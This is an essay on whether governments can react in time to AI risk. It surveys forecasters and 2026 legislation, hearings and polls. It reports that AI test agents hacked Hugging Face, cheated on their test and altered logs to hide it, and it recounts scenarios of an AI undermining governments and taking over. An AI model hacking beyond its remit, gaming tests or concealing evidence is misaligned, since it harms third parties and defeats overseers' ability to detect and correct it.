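Christiano argues for slowing down immediately because he thinks nobody is yet able to slow down later. He told Patel that companies' security was too weak, and that their risk assessment and governance were probably too immature for them to notice when things began to go wrong. If the United States delayed a dangerous system, a rival could steal the system, or the methods for building it, and carry on. Christiano therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which Constantin reported could take six to twelve months. In his lectures he described a moment when American officials decide that AI has become too dangerous, but an adversary already has the technology. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine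 governments* that Christiano considers this one of the most likely routes to disaster.

He also argued that a hostile AI, unlike the icebergs and viruses in Schubert's examples, might try to stop governments from responding. It could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against each other. If a government then took drastic steps to shut it down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. Even a decisive government could lose the public support it needed as a result.

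### Matthew Barnett on an inattentive humanity

Matthew Barnett was more confident in governments than Christiano. In November 2023 he argued that many stories about AI disaster relied on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", that society either doesn't notice the danger or does little about it. One such story, by the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, included an AI-designed virus that killed about a thousand people and a medical AI that hacked a large computing cluster. In the story, the public forgot each incident as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Schubert objected that people understand oil spills and don't expect them to grow, but would be frightened by harm from a poorly understood technology that became more powerful every year.

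Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point. Scientists signed the extinction statement, Britain held its summit and Biden issued his order while AI was still fairly harmless. He expected rules to become stricter as systems became more capable, since people would have years to get used to the risks and study them. He therefore urged effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited resources, to focus on making the rules good rather than on getting any rules at all. He worried about hasty laws like the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which made it a crime to bypass copy protection even for someone who infringed no copyright.

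Barnett also gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety regulations with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. For example, developers might have to test a model in a simulation, have a separate "lie detector" model judge its answers, or look for hidden motives in its internal workings. He did not claim that any of these methods would be foolproof.

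Barnett's forecast has eight years left, but progress has been less smooth than he expected. The order he cited as a clear sign of progress lasted less than fifteen months, and the arrangement that Trump created in 2026 is voluntary and concerned with hacking. California's SB 53 comes closest to what Barnett had in mind. It requires a developer to report a model that uses deception to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. That is weaker than requiring developers to look for deception. A probability of 60% still seems reasonable, but 90% looks too high.

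Timing is a bigger problem for Barnett's argument. A good rule adopted in 2034 would make his forecast correct, but would be no use if superintelligence had arrived in 2027. His optimism relied on AI improving slowly enough for regulators to learn from each generation of models, an assumption Christiano now doubts.

### Strong action, late

Carl Shulman, who has written about advanced AI and arms control since the 2000s, thinks the best time for states to intervene may be during an intelligence explosion, when recursive self-improvement makes AI progress suddenly much faster. In a 2024 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he said he did not favour using limited political support for an early pause, because a six-month delay would be more useful near the critical point, when researchers could study the dangerous systems directly and get help from AI. He also thought the evidence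 of danger would probably be stronger by then.

Shulman also recognizes that stopping would be hard. If AI can run factories and build robots, an economy might grow many times larger within a few years, and a country that held back could soon be unable to defend itself. He and Christiano both want to slow down at the most dangerous point, but they disagree about whether to wait until then. The answer depends on whether governments could stop quickly when the time came. Christiano's argument on this question seems stronger, at least until companies can keep their models from being stolen.

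Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would take charge of AGI development. He thought it absurd that the government would leave a start-up in control of a technology that could decide wars. He expected some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps a joint venture with AI laboratories and cloud companies rather than outright nationalization. He pointed to the government's abrupt change of course on COVID. His date has not passed, but so far the government has only set up a small testing centre and a voluntary review, and made a few mandatory interventions.

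Aschenbrenner's prediction shows that a response can be forceful without being the one pessimists want. The government project he predicted would try to build superintelligence before China did. He argued that state control would bring better security and a proper chain of command, and that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to work on safety. MIRI would expect the same project to cause the disaster pessimists fear.

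Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, explored both possibilities with four co-writers in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In the scenario, China steals a leading American company's model, and the US government gradually becomes more involved in the company's work. Researchers then find evidence that the newest system is working against them, and someone leaks it to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to carry on.

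In one ending of AI 2027, fear of China leads the committee to accept a superficial fix. The government gives the AI more and more responsibility, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other ending, the committee slows down, brings in outside experts and switches to a system whose reasoning people can read. The president uses emergency powers to transfer rival companies' computing power to the leading one. Humanity survives, but a handful of people end up with enormous power. AI 2027 does not recommend this path either.

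The government is heavily involved in both endings, which differ because of one close decision made by tired people with incomplete evidence. The scenario shows how things could go badly even after officials start paying attention, though it is not evidence that they will. Eli Lifland, one of its co-writers, has since become more worried about the timing. After reading new research on how much AI was speeding up its own development, he wrote that humanity might lose control of its future "within 3-12 months", as Dellinger (2026) reported in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*.

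### Whether a mediocre response could be enough

Holden Karnofsky relies less on institutions than any of these writers do. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he gave humanity more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on AI risk barely grew and made no surprising discoveries. Developers might use fairly basic methods, such as careful training and having AI systems check one another, and these might happen to be enough for the first very capable systems. Those systems could then help with alignment research, security and the detection of dangerous AI elsewhere. He argued that additional effort is especially valuable when the outcome is so uncertain, and he didn't mean his estimate to reassure anyone.

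In such a world, a government that did a few useful things late and badly might still make the difference, for instance by requiring better security or giving the companies a few extra months. But this works only if alignment is moderately easy. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If he is right, Karnofsky's story depends on a lot of luck, and a government relying on it would have to find out how hard alignment was before the companies went much further.

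## How governments have reacted to warnings, and what that shows

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The breach is the best test so far of whether a warning makes governments act, because it was public, alarming and well short of a catastrophe.

*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports what Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation group METR, told senators about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. Painter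 described the attack as an offshoot of that larger effort.

### What Washington did

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that this would leave the decision to the Trump administration.

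The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and could pay $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test when they entered another company's computers. Even so, the bill's wording is weakest for unreleased models, where the danger may first appear.

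The Senate was slower to start. On 10 September, Republican Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), the senators also seemed to be responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and said that both it and OpenAI cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. OpenAI answered that it had already investigated the breach and published a detailed report.

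Hawley held a hearing on 30 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to appear. Hawley proposed that developers pay for any damage their systems cause. The law professor Paul Ohm urged senators to consider strict liability for cases where an AI agent injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. Strict liability requires no proof of intent or carelessness.

Republican objections stopped two attempts to pass AI bills quickly in the US Senate. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to his AI Emergency Button Act, a procedure that a single objection can stop. His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before anyone understood the technology, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı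 (*ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*). Another Republican objection then stopped an AI safety bill from the Democrat Mark Warner. The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

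*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 14 September President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later he still signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each board read the results. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", and that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

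By late November, none of this had put a new legal duty on AI developers. The Kill Switch Act was still in committee, the senators' letters were requests, and the accord is voluntary. The courts may still impose a binding restriction as a result of the breach. A group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI under California's existing computer-access law, seeking an order that would bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

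Other governments mostly issued statements. In the week of 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and a UN-backed scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that Trump told the General Assembly he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The United States and China did agree that month to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

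### Do warning shots help?

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming incident, short of catastrophe, that might move institutions to act. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told Hawley's hearing that the recent incidents were warning shots and that "next time, we may not be so lucky".

What followed the breach gives optimists some support. Schubert had doubted that the public would forget AI incidents as quickly as it did in Hobbhahn's 2023 story, and in this case he was right. Members of both parties were still writing bills and holding hearings months later. The breach also supports Rohin Shah's guess that someone would catch AI systems deceiving people before the deception became lethal. Shah expected researchers to then fix the underlying fault, but the evidence for that is less encouraging. Hobbhahn testified that models were improving faster than the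 tools for monitoring them. When a senator asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people could not follow, he answered "minus 12 months", meaning that they had reached that point a year earlier.

Nate Soares argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that even a very loud warning would achieve little. His example was COVID-19, which killed millions and, whatever its origin, gave governments an excellent reason to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. They didn't, although only a few researchers wanted to do such work and almost no money depended on it. Soares concluded that governments would hardly do better against a rich industry. His example is a little weaker now, because Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in May 2025. However, the order came five years after the pandemic began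 and did not ban privately funded work.

Governments may not need an accident before they act. Barnett argued this from the events of 2023, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a newer example. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that his company's model Claude Mythos Preview had made the risk to cybersecurity undeniable, and that many policymakers had become more willing to act. The federal order on testing models for hacking skills came the same month as his essay. Showing what a model could do seems to have achieved about as much as the breach did.

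But the order was about hacking because the demonstration was. The best reason to think that warning shots can mislead is that officials tend to respond to the details of the last incident, and the next one may be different. A shutdown power is useful against an agent that somebody has noticed, but the agents in the July test tampered with the records people would use to notice them.

Congress's failure to pass a law in four months is weak evidence about how it would respond to something worse. It passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but took 22 months after the collapse of Lehman Brothers to pass the Dodd-Frank financial reforms. Congress can act very fast after thousands of deaths, but is usually slow after anything less. For AI, this is reassuring only if humanity can recover from the first incident that kills many people.

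### Laws and models move at different speeds

Amodei's essay mainly argues that governments are responding too slowly to AI. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If the trend lasts another year or two, he expects what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Congress can take longer than that to pass one law. He thought the measures governments were taking by June 2026 were "at least a year out of step".

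He also says Anthropic did not ask for stronger rules sooner because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risk. Anthropic therefore supported laws, including ones in California, New York and Illinois, that made companies disclose their safety practices and report incidents. It hoped to use the evidence to write better rules later. Amodei now wants the government to treat frontier models as it treats aircraft, with compulsory tests and the power to block or reverse a release.

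This strategy was reasonable if there would be enough time between the evidence and the danger, but Amodei now doubts that there will be. Barnett's forecast has the same weakness.

The record in Congress supports Amodei's view. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and on safeguards for it, and Congress did little in response. In September 2026 senators from both parties were negotiating the bill that had the best chance of moving that year. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of the month and that it was unclear whether anyone could introduce a bill before the election. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while the Kill Switch Act was still in committee. If Congress had passed that act on the last day of 2026, the department's rules would have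 been due at the end of March 2027. Hobbhahn told the senators that laboratories could develop fully automated AI researchers within two years, so a law passed early in 2027 might still be in time, but one that took as long as Dodd-Frank probably would not be.

OpenAI's leaders say the company can slow itself down. Altman said on 29 September that it was "pacing" its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model. The day before, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Altman and Amodei had briefed the UN Security Council the previous week, when they and the head of Hugging Face called for international cooperation and common testing standards. Christiano, now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, hopes governments will slow development too.

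Anthropic and OpenAI both stand to gain or lose a great deal from what governments do. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that a leaked draft of Anthropic's share prospectus pointed to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Large companies can afford compulsory testing more easily than start-ups can, so calling for regulation can be a way to keep rivals out. Voluntary pacing appeals to a company that would rather not have a regulator. But self-interest does not explain everything. Trump asked why chief executives would request rules that could cripple their own companies, and one plausible answer is that they are frightened. Their statements against their own interest, such as Amodei's call for a slowdown,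 seem to deserve more weight than their statements about their own precautions.

### What should governments be trying to do?

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, think governments are most likely to fail by overreacting. The investor Marc Andreessen argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI could speed up medicine, science and economic growth, so each year of delay leads to preventable deaths, though nobody can identify the people who would have lived. He thinks it is a mistake to believe that AI will decide to kill people, because a program has no goals of its own. He also thinks large companies exploit sincere fears to get rules that protect them from competition. Trump's adviser David Sacks goes further and attributes the alarm to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

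The argument that delay does harm is strong. Grace's example of the delayed streptococcus vaccine also shows how many people can die when a technology is held back. Emergency powers tend to outlast emergencies, and an agency that can switch off any large AI system could abuse that power. The claim that software has no goals is much weaker after July 2026, when hundreds of agents worked together for days on something their developer did not want, whether or not one calls that having a goal.

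Andreessen thinks a competent government would let large and small companies build freely, leave open-source models alone, use AI to strengthen defences against crime and attack, and keep the West ahead of China. By that standard, the American response in 2026 was fairly good. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, would call the same response a disaster. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, wants governments to license AI systems before companies develop them, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on recursive self-improvement. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September comes close to this. It would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules. British lawmakers have also proposed a ban, according to *The Growing Push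 to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026), though the British government has shown no interest in one.

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan also objected to the emphasis on extinction. Replying to that year's one-sentence statement, they argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it and use it to gain wealth and power. The company heads who signed the statement were among those best placed to do this. They thought runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, while existing systems were already hurting people and adding to inequality. They asked why anyone should trust governments to handle future dangers if those governments would not do the hard work on present ones.

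They said extreme risks should not dominate the discussion, but did not say they should be ignored. They also asked whether a majority anywhere wanted godlike AI. MIRI would be happy to put that question to a vote. In their view, a competent government would reduce the harm AI does now, keep a few companies from accumulating too much power, and let the public decide what sort of AI it wants. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed part of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They recommended making society more resilient, for example through incident reporting and better cyber defences, and warned that attempts to restrict who may have AI would concentrate power.

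In 2023, Howard and Narayanan assumed that runaway AI was some way off. That now looks doubtful, because experienced researchers put it within a few years or less. Their point about power has held up better, since the 2026 accord left safety mostly to the companies that signed it. Nearly everyone except the accelerationists would accept independent audits, incident reports and liability for damage, which all help against a careless company, whether the eventual harm is discrimination, a cyberattack or loss of control. The two groups disagree about halting training or requiring licenses, because Howard and Narayanan expect such measures to strengthen the strongest companies.

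### What voters want, and how much they care

Most Americans wanted AI rules well before the breach.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 5,410 US adults | Whether government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% speed |
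| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | What should happen with superhuman AI | 64% say nobody should build it until it is proven safe, or ever |

These results are weaker evidence of public opinion on loss of control than they seem. Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which people may support because they don't want their personal details stolen. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for the position its survey found support for, and many respondents had probably never thought about superhuman AI before they were asked about it.

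People can also support something without caring much about it. Each month Gallup asks about a thousand adults to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and through 2025 about 1 percent or fewer mentioned technology of any kind. When so few people put the issue first, a politician could ignore an 80 percent majority at little risk. Such indifference is one of the conditions under which Schubert expected sleepwalking.

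Voters had begun to care more about AI by the midterm elections of November 2026, though mostly about issues other than the risk from AGI. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on jobs lost to AI, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring safety did well, which might change what politicians are willing to risk.

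The new majority will have more power to pass AI legislation. House Democrats chose Lieu for their fourth-highest post on 18 November. He wants the Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ends, and he is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The other main House proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would set federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July.

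Sponsors of a federal law first have to settle what happens to state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding "new substantive obligations" in the areas it covers, so a weak federal law could replace stronger state ones. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would set a federal minimum and let states go further, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no bill text had followed. Lieu says he would reject a bill that treated the federal standard as a ceiling. Companies have reason to want a ceiling, because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty.

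China is another obstacle, and each party is divided over it. At Hawley's hearing the Republican Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did, and the Democrat Gary Peters said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that a government which tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy. If Gallego is right, China has a motive to keep AI under control, but it could still restrict what its citizens use while racing to build something stronger in a laboratory.

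The president can also veto any bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes. On the day of the accord, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" AI and asked why he would want to do anything with China when America was ahead. But he had moved from "hoax" to a signed accord in two weeks, so his position may be less fixed than it sounds.
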